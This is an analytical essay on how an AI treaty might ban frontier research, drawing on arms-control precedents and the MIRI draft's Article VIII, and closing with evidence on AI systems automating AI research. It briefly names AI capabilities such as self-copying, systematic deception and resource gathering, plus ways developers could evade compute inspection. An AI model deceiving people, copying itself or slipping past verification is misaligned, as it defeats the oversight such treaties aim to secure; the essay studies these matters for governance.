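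Both leaders assumed that a programme confined to laboratories would lose much of its value. Gorbachev had argued in 1985 that interest in space weapons would disappear if a ban stopped the work before outdoor tests. American supporters of the broad reading feared the same thing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a statement in the Congressional Record of May 1987, warns that the narrow reading would turn SDI into an "endless, wasteful" research programme and eventually choke it off. That did not happen quickly, since by Bunn's account SDI spent about $20 billion up to fiscal year 1990, while the government officially kept to the narrow reading. But many of SDI's supporters expected the treaty to change or end, and researchers who thought the limit permanent might have had more trouble raising money.

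The programme's managers also designed tests to stay technically within the rules. One plan, Zenith Star, would have put a laser into orbit. Its brightness, a measure of how tightly it concentrated its power, would have been about 10<sup>18</sup> watts per steradian, enough to destroy an unprotected missile hundreds of kilometres away. The Pentagon argued that the test was lawful partly because the target rockets would accelerate downwards, unlike attacking missiles. Another plan was to test "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors meant for orbit, by launching them from the ground and letting them fall back. Because they would not enter orbit during the tests, the Pentagon did not count them as space-based. Bunn thinks that launching them this way was legal but defeated the purpose of the rule, and that the interceptors' sensors may still have broken it.

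In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, who later became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, suggested a better standard, which was to ask whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union conduct the same test. This standard is useful because it makes a government judge its own work by what a rival could observe. It gives little weight to secret reasons why a test is harmless, such as the fact that a laser turns too slowly to follow a missile.

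The treaty also limited the sharing of knowledge. Agreed Statement G, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from giving other states blueprints or technical descriptions made for building the restricted systems. So the parties could study missile defence freely at home but could not share the results in usable form. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the treaty six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

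### Banning the explosion and leaving the simulation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion, for weapons or for civilian purposes, but it does not prohibit designing a bomb. According to its preamble, ending explosions would still constrain the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. A designer can calculate how a new warhead should behave, but without an explosion it is hard to be sure that the calculation includes everything important. How much this matters depends on the design. The United States dropped a simple uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design, but a state would take a great risk by relying on an untested design for a compact hydrogen bomb.

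States may still simulate explosions on computers. By the usual reading, they may also conduct subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with chemical explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. This research is most useful to states that already have good test data. The United States can compare its simulations with the records of more than 1,000 past tests, while a newcomer has no such records. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996, partly because it thought the nuclear powers would be able to go on improving their weapons without explosions.

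A cap on AI training might favour the leaders in the same way. They have results from many large runs and can use them to judge which small experiments are likely to hold up at scale.

The test ban has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Of these, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors operates anyway, and between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only state known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion. The norm against testing has therefore been stronger than the treaty's legal status would suggest, perhaps partly because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and easy to recognise.

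### Two bans on design work

In 1993 the US Congress passed the Spratt-Furse provision. It barred the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, from "research and development which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third that of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters feared that smaller weapons would make nuclear war easier to start. The law still allowed work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons and research on other countries' possible bombs.

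The ban's wording covered much earlier stages of work than the ABM Treaty did, because almost any study of a small warhead "could lead to" production. Officials in George W. Bush's administration complained that it had a chilling effect, since laboratory staff could not tell where permitted study ended. In 2003 Congress repealed the ban but still required the department to get specific approval before starting engineering development of such a weapon. This moved the limit from research to engineering development, which has a formal starting point. The United States did not produce a new low-yield design while the ban lasted, but it had also stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and had little demand for new warheads, so it is hard to tell how much effect the ban itself had.

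Compliance with Spratt–Furse was easier to check than compliance with a treaty would be. The law applied to a few laboratories that depended on public money, and Congress could examine their budgets and question their directors. The United States did not have to convince any foreign government that the research had stopped.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers tried to limit design work internationally. Most of it dealt with uranium, plutonium and the equipment for making them. But Section T listed activities that could contribute to designing a bomb, and Iran promised not to engage in them:

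- designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- work on systems that set off explosives at many points at once, if suitable for a bomb;
- work on special high-speed and X-ray cameras for studying such explosions;
- work on neutron sources driven by explosives.

A commission of the parties could approve the detonation systems and cameras for monitored non-nuclear uses, but not the computer models or neutron sources. With a list like this, inspectors don't have to prove intent in every case, and researchers can see fairly clearly what to avoid. However, the list covers only the activities its drafters thought of.

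The parties soon disagreed about who could verify compliance with Section T of the Iran nuclear deal. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the agency's tools in this area were limited. He saw no commitment by Iran in Section T to make declarations or give access, as it had agreed to do elsewhere in the deal. Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to verify Section T. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that without inspections the deal was an empty promise. Others thought the agency's general right to request access to suspicious sites was enough. Even with access, inspectors would have had far more trouble finding a computer model than a detonation system, because a model can be copied, encrypted or kept on an ordinary machine.

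The deal collapsed before anyone resolved the question. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits on its nuclear programme the next year. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany brought back United Nations sanctions, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended. By late 2026, Section T had had no effect for about a year. It lapsed for reasons that had little to do with its wording, so the record doesn't show whether a list of banned design activities could work under a stable agreement.

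### What a field test would be in AI

These agreements offer several models for an AI treaty.

| What the rule limits | Weapons example | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the work | Biological Weapons Convention | Research meant to produce more capable frontier models | The same experiment can serve a permitted purpose |
| Where the work could lead | Spratt–Furse | Research that could lead to such models | Researchers often cannot know in advance |
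| The first visible test | ABM Treaty | A large run that checks whether a method works at scale | The run may produce a usable model |
| Listed activities | Section T | Named kinds of experiment | The list ages, and computer work is easy to hide |

An AI treaty could follow the ABM Treaty's approach by allowing small experiments and banning large validation runs, which test a method at or near the scale of the best models. This is attractive because methods that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a validation run, like a field test, shows whether a method works at scale. Validation runs also occupy thousands of chips, so outsiders are more likely to notice them than to notice the small experiments that precede them.

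Bunn proposed a similar approach for space technologies that might be weapons. Tests above a low threshold would require notice and discussion, and only those above a much higher one would be illegal. The MIRI draft's two limits on training have the same structure. But Bunn could set his thresholds far from ordinary uses. He estimated that a space laser would need a brightness of about 10<sup>22</sup> watts per steradian against protected missiles, while civilian lasers generally needed a millionth of that or less. A limit between those levels would have stopped weapons without disturbing communications or science.

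AI has no such gap. Scher and colleagues note that many useful models of 2025 took only a few times more compute than their proposed ban would allow. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about five times the limit. They chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Raising it enough to allow such models may therefore also allow the training the treaty is meant to prevent.

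The comparison between weapons and AI is weakest after a successful test. A successful trial of an interceptor did not give a country a missile defence, because the country still had to build factories, launchers and radars, and its rivals could watch it do so. If a validation run in AI succeeds, the trained weights it produces may already be the more capable model, and the laboratory can copy them and put them to use within days. Nuclear simulations differ from AI research in a similar way, because a simulated bomb cannot explode, while an AI model on a computer is the actual system. A violator may therefore already have the model it wanted by the time outsiders confirm that a banned run took place.

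So states would need to enforce an AI treaty before a training run finishes, whereas the ABM Treaty could rely on a response afterwards. That makes advance notice and monitoring during training much more important. A treaty could also allow some validation runs if the laboratory destroyed the weights. But the laboratory would still know that the method works, and inspectors would have to be confident that nobody had copied the weights.

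Some AI research has no equivalent of a field test. A new way of running an existing model, such as having it check its own answers, may need no training run. A state could download a strong open-weight model and try such methods on it with modest equipment. A ban that applied only to large training runs would not cover this work, or the many improvements that only speed up a known calculation.

The research limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to close this gap. They also cover research that would make the agreement harder to verify, presumably including methods for training large models on scattered chips. The ABM Treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missile defences from them, but it did not ban research into how to do so.

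## Defining the prohibited research

A limit on training runs can rest on a number, but a limit on research has to describe the prohibited work clearly enough for a laboratory director to tell whether an experiment is legal. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the effects of a vague definition in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Some companies give up more than the law requires, others break it by accident and face punishment, and the public gets less protection and more litigation.

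A drafter can define the research by its purpose, by a list of methods, by its measured effect, by the resources it uses or by who does it. Six invented projects help to compare these definitions:

- An AI company devises a new attention method. Attention is the part of a transformer that works out which earlier words matter for the next one. The new method cuts the compute for a large training run by 30 per cent.
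- A university mathematician proves a theorem about optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. The theorem implies that one optimiser needs fewer steps than another, but the mathematician runs no experiments.
- A hospital group compresses the numbers in a diagnostic model, storing each with fewer digits, so that the model fits on a phone.
- A university team finds a way to train one model on small groups of chips in several cities, which is called decentralised training.
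- An AI company improves its synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model, by filtering out wrong answers to mathematics problems more reliably.
- Neuroscientists record how the connections between a mouse's brain cells change as it learns, and publish a rule that describes the change.

Most supporters of a ban would presumably want it to cover the attention method, the decentralised training and the synthetic data, but not the work of the hospital or the neuroscientists. They might disagree about whether it should cover the theorem.

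### Purpose

A clause based on purpose might read:

> No party shall conduct or permit research intended to make general-purpose AI models more capable or cheaper to train.

This would apply from the first day of a project, and it would cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who admits to knowing almost nothing about policy, suggests making it illegal to write an artificial general intelligence (AGI), to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one. AGI usually means AI that can do all kinds of mental work about as well as people. The need to prove intent may not make such a ban unworkable, since courts already decide whether a killer meant to kill. The authorities would also presumably close a company that hired nuclear scientists to blow up a city, even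 if its staff had so far done only theoretical work. Benson-Tilsen thinks a ban would slow AGI research even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to publish and to have society's approval.

A definition based on purpose is weak because a company can easily restate its purpose. It can take AGI out of its job descriptions, or say it is building a scientific tool that can think but not act. A genetics laboratory that wants to analyse long stretches of DNA might develop the same attention method as a company pursuing AGI. To tell these projects apart, an inspector would need grant applications, budgets, internal messages and interviews. Collecting them is intrusive, and people who expect an inspection can prepare for it.

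The MIRI draft treaty avoids part of this problem. Under its definitions, the parties presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that aim. But this presumption does not apply to experiments too small to break the limits.

### A list of methods

Drafters could instead name the forbidden subjects:

> No party shall conduct or permit research on new attention methods, new optimisers, new ways of producing or selecting training data, or ways of training one model at several sites.

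Researchers can check their plans against a list like this, and inspectors can use it to check a laboratory's code. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only whether it contains, for example, a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. For this to work, the system would have to resist manipulation, and the inspectors would need to be sure the laboratory had shown it everything.

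The list covers the attention method, and also the theorem unless the drafters limit the list to experiments. It does not cover the hospital's compression or any new approach that falls outside its headings. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, does not fit neatly into today's stages of pre-training, post-training and use. A list written today could miss the next approach, just as one written around AlphaGo might have missed language models.

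Scher and colleagues therefore add a "whitelist" of permitted methods. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques that the treaty's technical body had approved. Such a list becomes too strict rather than too loose as it ages, because it excludes anything new until it is approved. Inspectors would need the full training code for each run, and would have to judge whether a variation on an approved method counts as a new one. The whitelist applies only to these larger runs, so it would not stop the mathematician or a team that tried new methods on small models.

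### Measured effect

A rule could ignore names and motives and look only at results:

> No party shall conduct or permit research that yields a compute-equivalent gain of more than 1.2 over the methods known when this agreement began.

If a training run used to take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the new attention method reduces this to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, the gain is:

10<sup>22</sup> / (7 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 1.43

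That is over the limit, but the company may not learn this from its first experiments. Suppose the gain grows by 9 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. A test at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP is four tenfold steps lower, so it would show a gain of only 1.43 / 1.09<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.01. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a saving of 1 per cent, and the company could honestly report that it had found no effect.

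Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text similarly made almost no difference at the scales where researchers had worked out the old rule, and outperformed it only in larger training runs.

To settle the question for the attention method, inspectors would have to carry out both full-sized runs, which would take 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total, or about a month on 16 H100s. They would then have done the experiment that the treaty forbids, and everyone involved would know that the method works.

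The result also depends on what the inspectors compare the method with. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially relative to one older method and not at all relative to another. An effect-based clause would therefore need an annex that specifies the reference method, the performance test and the amount of compute. Negotiators could change what the ban covers by changing any of these.

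Small gains are also a problem because they compound. Suppose five teams each find an improvement of 1.15, which is legal on its own. If the improvements are independent, together they give 1.15<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.01, so a training run at the legal limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could do what previously took 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. In practice the improvements would probably overlap, as they did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. With the same degree of overlap on a logarithmic scale, the five would give about 1.6, still well above 1.2.

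The treaty could apply the limit to the combined gain of all methods discovered since it began. The first 1.15x improvement would then be legal, but a second, no larger than the first, could bring the total to 1.32x and put the team that found it in violation. Researchers could not tell whether their work was legal without knowing what everyone else had found, including in countries that keep their results secret.

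This definition also misses decentralised training almost entirely. Training over slow connections usually takes more compute, so the gain is below 1. Supporters of a treaty worry about the method because it would help developers hide training from inspectors.

### Resources

A clause based on resources avoids having to judge the ideas at all:

> No one shall use more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a year on experiments for an AI research project without a licence.

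Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and see records of what ran on them, but would not have to understand the method being tested. The mathematician, the hospital and the neuroscientists could continue their work. However, about half of the innovations in Barnett's count of published methods needed less compute than the limit, so many such discoveries would also be legal.

The limit also depends on which computation counts toward it. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), developers could leave substantial parts of their work unreported if the rules counted only complete training runs and not repeated calculations or abandoned attempts. For example, a team could run 20 experiments of 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each and report only the one that worked, though all 20 together used 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The same paper treats companies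 in a formal partnership as a single developer so that they cannot split the total among themselves.

The MIRI draft addresses several similar workarounds. Large searches for the best training settings count toward a developer's compute total if they change a model's parameters. Further training of existing models has a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers also cannot reduce their total by calculating with less precise numbers.

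A limit on training alone would not cover improvements in how models run. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, many laws are based on the assumption that more pre-training is the way to better AI, while companies increasingly improve their models by having them reason for longer when answering. The sample clause also covers experiments with such methods, but inspectors enforcing it would have to distinguish those experiments from ordinary customer use on the same chips.

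Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as methods and chips improve. The Center for Data Innovation compares two laws on this point. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's thresholds and lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, requires only an annual reassessment.

### People and organisations

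The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. It proposes this for regulating risks, not for banning research, but a treaty could borrow the approach:

> No organisation that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and nobody who did research there in the past five years, shall do machine learning research without a licence.

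A definition that covered everything the leading companies do would include the routine data work that is hard to describe in a list. Inspectors could start with company accounts, staff lists and employment records, which are easier to get than evidence of intent.

But the attention method would need a licence at the company and none at a university, though it is equally useful in both. The clause would also not cover the university team that works on decentralised training. The drafters could widen it to everyone with the relevant skills, but estimates of that group's size differ enormously. Scher gives a range from thousands (technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies), and considers tens of thousands reasonable. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he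 would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### The two versions of Article VIII

The article on research in MIRI's draft treaty has two published versions, both of which combine several of these approaches. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The other is in the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both define a broad category of "restricted research", which an international body would divide into work it bans and work it allows under monitoring.

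In the book's version, Article VIII restricts improvements to frontier methods that would increase "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The treaty defines these methods to include architectures, optimisers and ways of producing and selecting data. Improvements of any size count, so the attention method and the synthetic data clearly qualify, and the theorem probably does. A company couldn't get around the rule by dividing a large advance into small steps. But a company that found a slightly cheaper way to run an existing model would also be doing restricted research, so the international body would have to deal with a lot of ordinary engineering.

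The paper's version covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. Better training methods count if they would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. Most routine work would remain permitted, but the paper doesn't quantify either word. A company could argue that a 30 per cent saving in compute is not dramatic, yet five independent savings of that size would make training about six times as efficient. Researchers would also have to predict where their work might lead, as American weapons scientists did under the Spratt–Furse provision.

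The versions also treat other kinds of AI differently. The book's version restricts all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". This stops developers from escaping the treaty by switching to a different approach, which Scher and colleagues think would probably need far less compute. But read literally, the wording also covers rule-based programs, such as one that plans a bus timetable. The paper's version covers other approaches only if they would advance towards superintelligence. Its commentary mentions connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, as a field that the treaty might one day have to restrict. This wording would leave most neuroscience unrestricted, but somebody would have to recognise a dangerous new approach before it had produced many results.

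The book's provision on decentralised training covers all "distributed or decentralized" methods and any training method designed for consumer hardware. Companies train every large model on many chips at once, so "distributed" could include standard engineering inside a single data centre. The paper's version covers methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that developers have designed specifically to evade the compute limits. This is better targeted, but it again raises questions about intent, because the university team could say that it only wanted to help laboratories with slow connections.

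The paper's version permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general capabilities, which protects the hospital. The book's Article VIII has no such exemption, although another article allows exceptions for training medical and self-driving systems. Because the book's version also covers more efficient "use" of AI, it might restrict the hospital's compression method if frontier developers used similar ones. The paper's exemption leaves a loophole, however, because a compression method developed for a diagnostic model may work equally well on a general-purpose one. Benson-Tilsen has suggested banning any system that other researchers could copy into a different field with good results. That would close the loophole, but it would probably also ban the hospital's method.

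Both versions deal poorly with new ways of running an existing model. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would need to cover advances in inference, the stage when a trained model produces answers. But the definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. The paper's general wording about advancing towards superintelligence might still cover these techniques, while the book's more specific list probably would not.

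In both versions, officials can revise the definitions, and the head of the technical body can change the boundary immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, a 15-member council can decide by majority in the book's version, while the United States and China each have a veto in the paper's version. If they disagreed about what "significantly" means, the word could stay undefined for years.

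The drafters treat the details as unsettled. They leave much to unwritten annexes and call many of their numbers guesses. The book's version comes with a warning that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". After the paper came out, one of its authors said they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. In later work on verification, Scher also leaves open which research to ban, and notes that the choice affects how easily inspectors could recognise forbidden work on monitored chips.

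### Defining a ban by the outcome it is meant to prevent

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, criticises such definitions because nobody can enforce a law that applies only to AI that leads to extinction before it is too late. Hernandez wants the law to prohibit measurable precursors and to hold companies liable for them regardless of intent.

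Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These are benchmarks for inspectors and export officials rather than treaty bans, but they give officials something to measure. Hernandez suggests, only as illustrations, that equivalents for AI could include an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

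Hernandez also responds to Benson-Tilsen's point that criminal law manages with vague definitions. He argues that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits. An AI ban would more likely resemble the European Union's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines. Companies would treat the fines as a business expense and exploit every gap in the wording, as many do with tax law. If policymakers have no better definition, Hernandez expects them to choose compute limits, which companies would also learn to get around. LawAI calls the general problem "governance misspecification", which occurs when a rule relies on a substitute for its real target and the two diverge.

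Some readers replied that the criticism missed its target because most serious proposals already limit compute or chips. Hernandez accepted that the original claim was probably too broad. The MIRI draft partly supports these readers, since its training limits do not depend on the definition of superintelligence. But the paper's version of Article VIII includes the phrase "toward ASI", which does depend on that definition, so the criticism applies more to that version than to the book's.

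Another reader argued for starting with a ban that is broader than necessary and narrowing it as knowledge improves. During the wait for an exact definition, the technology advances and its supporters may gain influence. Hernandez agreed that action should not wait for a perfect definition.

Hernandez and a commenter disagreed about the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features, such as magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Hernandez thought the list made the ban usable as law. The commenter replied that many of the listed features had more to do with a gun's appearance than its power, and that more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. The commenter thought American and Chinese leaders should publish a list of forbidden activities and add that any newly discovered route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernandez objected that company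 lawyers would look for gaps in whatever text the leaders signed.

A commenter who had worked in Tokyo described an alternative used by Japan's tax authority, which punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and publishes non-binding explanations of its approach. An AI authority could do the same. This may work well within one country, but it would be harder between rival governments, because each would suspect the other of using that discretion to its own advantage.

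One commenter proposed banning all systems except those that are "verifiably incapable", such as models trained only on protein structures. A critic objected that by the same logic a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. Another participant pointed out that some things are easy to rule out, since nothing built to a design from 1925 can be a nuclear weapon. The whitelist of training methods applies a similar idea, because officials can approve old methods whose results they already know.

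Hernandez's solution suits finished AI systems better than research. Inspectors can test whether a model can copy itself, but a theorem or a set of training texts has no behaviour to test. A research ban has to define what it prohibits in terms of things that exist before the finished system, such as code, data and records of experiments.

### The six projects compared

The table shows whether each definition covers the six projects. The first five rows use the sample clauses, and the last two show what falls under restricted research in the MIRI drafts.

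| Definition | Attention method | Optimiser theorem | Phone compression | Decentralised training | Synthetic data | Mouse study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes, if the company admits its aim | No | No | If meant for general-purpose models | Yes, if the company admits its aim | No |
| List of methods | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured effect | Yes, but small tests may miss it | Unknown without experiments | No | No | Depends on the test | No |
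| Resources | Only large tests | No | No | Only large tests | Only large tests | No |
| People and organisations | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Article VIII, book | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Article VIII, paper | Unclear | Probably not | No | Probably | Unclear | No |

The list handles the clear cases best, but it would age quickly and would restrict the mathematician. A better rule would combine a short list with a compute limit and a whitelist. The treaty would ban decentralised training by name, because it threatens verification whether or not it saves compute. Other research would be unrestricted below the compute limit and need a licence above it. Companies with large numbers of chips would have to register and report all their experiments, so that they could not split a large project into small ones. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could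 use only approved methods.

Purpose and measured effect would matter less. Courts could reserve prison for people who knowingly broke the rules, and officials could use measured gains to decide when to lower the limits, but neither purpose nor effect would determine whether a researcher needed a licence.

Under this combination, the mathematician, the hospital and the neuroscientists could work without permission, but the university team would have to stop. The AI company could invent its attention method and try it on small models, but it would need a licence to confirm the 1.43 gain and approval to use the method in a larger training run.

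The hospital would fall outside the rule because its experiments are small, not because they are medical, which makes the rule easier to defend. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025), a paper mostly about other subjects such as the status of human embryos, that exceptions encourage other groups to lobby for their own. A rule that exempted medicine would soon face requests from defence, finance and education. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people can agree on a more complicated boundary once everyone understands it and knows that others do too. Until then, a blunt rule may be the best available.

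The combination still allows a lot of progress. Five teams could each legally discover an improvement of 1.15, and a state that left the treaty could use all five at once. Scher acknowledges that checking the methods used on monitored chips cannot stop a secret data centre from developing new methods and training with them. So this rule would mainly keep new methods out of declared training runs, and would do less to prevent their discovery.

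It would also leave some terms vague. Officials would have to decide when a diagnostic model that answers questions about any subject has become a general-purpose model, and when a change to an approved method makes it a new one. The book's draft partly addresses the second question by letting its agency approve a set of small changes before each training run.

Data would be the hardest part to define. Scher suggests limiting how much of the training text AI systems may write, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover. But the company in the example could keep the same amount of text, the same model and the same subject, and still get better results by filtering out more wrong answers. Officials would have to either approve filtering as a general method, which would allow some of the progress the treaty is meant to stop, or review the changes companies make to their data every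 day.

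## Limiting AI systems that do AI research

A rule can also restrict AI research done by AI systems but not research done by people. Many of the limits that American politicians and AI developers discussed in 2026 were of this kind. Automated AI research, done largely by AI systems instead of people, could weaken a cap on training faster. If automation doubled the historical pace of progress, a run below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold could match today's largest legal run after about 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

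### From completing code to choosing experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, traces how the company's own staff handed over more and more of their work:

- From 2023 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their own files.
- From 2025 they gave tasks to coding agents, which wrote and edited whole files. People set the task and reviewed the result.
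- By mid-2026 agents could run the code, study the results, try again and pass hours of work to other agents. People still chose the question and decided what counted as a good answer.
- In a possible last step, AI systems would choose the research, carry it out and train their own successors. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and gives no date for it.

Some older tools do not fit this sequence. Researchers have long used programs that try many combinations of training settings and keep the best. These programs can run overnight unattended, but they search only the options someone gave them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, goes further. A language model writes candidate algorithms, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind has used it to improve chip designs and the training of AI models.

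The idea of recursive self-improvement dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Authors now use the term for very different stages of automation. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own, which does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a loop that builds up gradually and is already emerging inside the leading companies. *Recursive self improvement is three different things* applies the term even to better scaffolding, the software around a model that divides up tasks and supplies tools, although the model stays the same.

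Huxiu's Chinese article *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. The system must find its own weaknesses, then propose and make changes. The results must pass an independent evaluation, and each round must need less human involvement. All public examples meet this test only in part. A law that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it could therefore cover most of what AI companies do or none of it.

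### How far automation has gone

AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, while the rest of the work stays the same. The whole job then becomes

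1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times faster, and even instant coding could only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's figure, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. People may also use cheap code to test more ideas of lower value.

Experiments are a better guide to how well AI systems do AI research than the number of lines of code they write. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the comparison between models is fair.

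In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not carry over well to full-sized models.

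Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Mythos Preview for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

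Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a new training method. They chose a recent human-devised method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, and gave the task to models that had never seen the paper describing the method. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test is an early version and covers only one method, but inventing a training method is closer to the last step of automation than writing code is.

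METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure whether AI systems that do AI research make a company's research faster overall. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of tests had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

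METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

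Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds no significant start-to-finish acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he did not claim that this process runs by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

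These statements are compatible if AI helped with many parts of the work without changing the overall trend. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely. OpenAI is in between. An employee quoted in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments.

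Forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research sooner than they did before. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The forecast relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so it is not independent of evidence like METR's.

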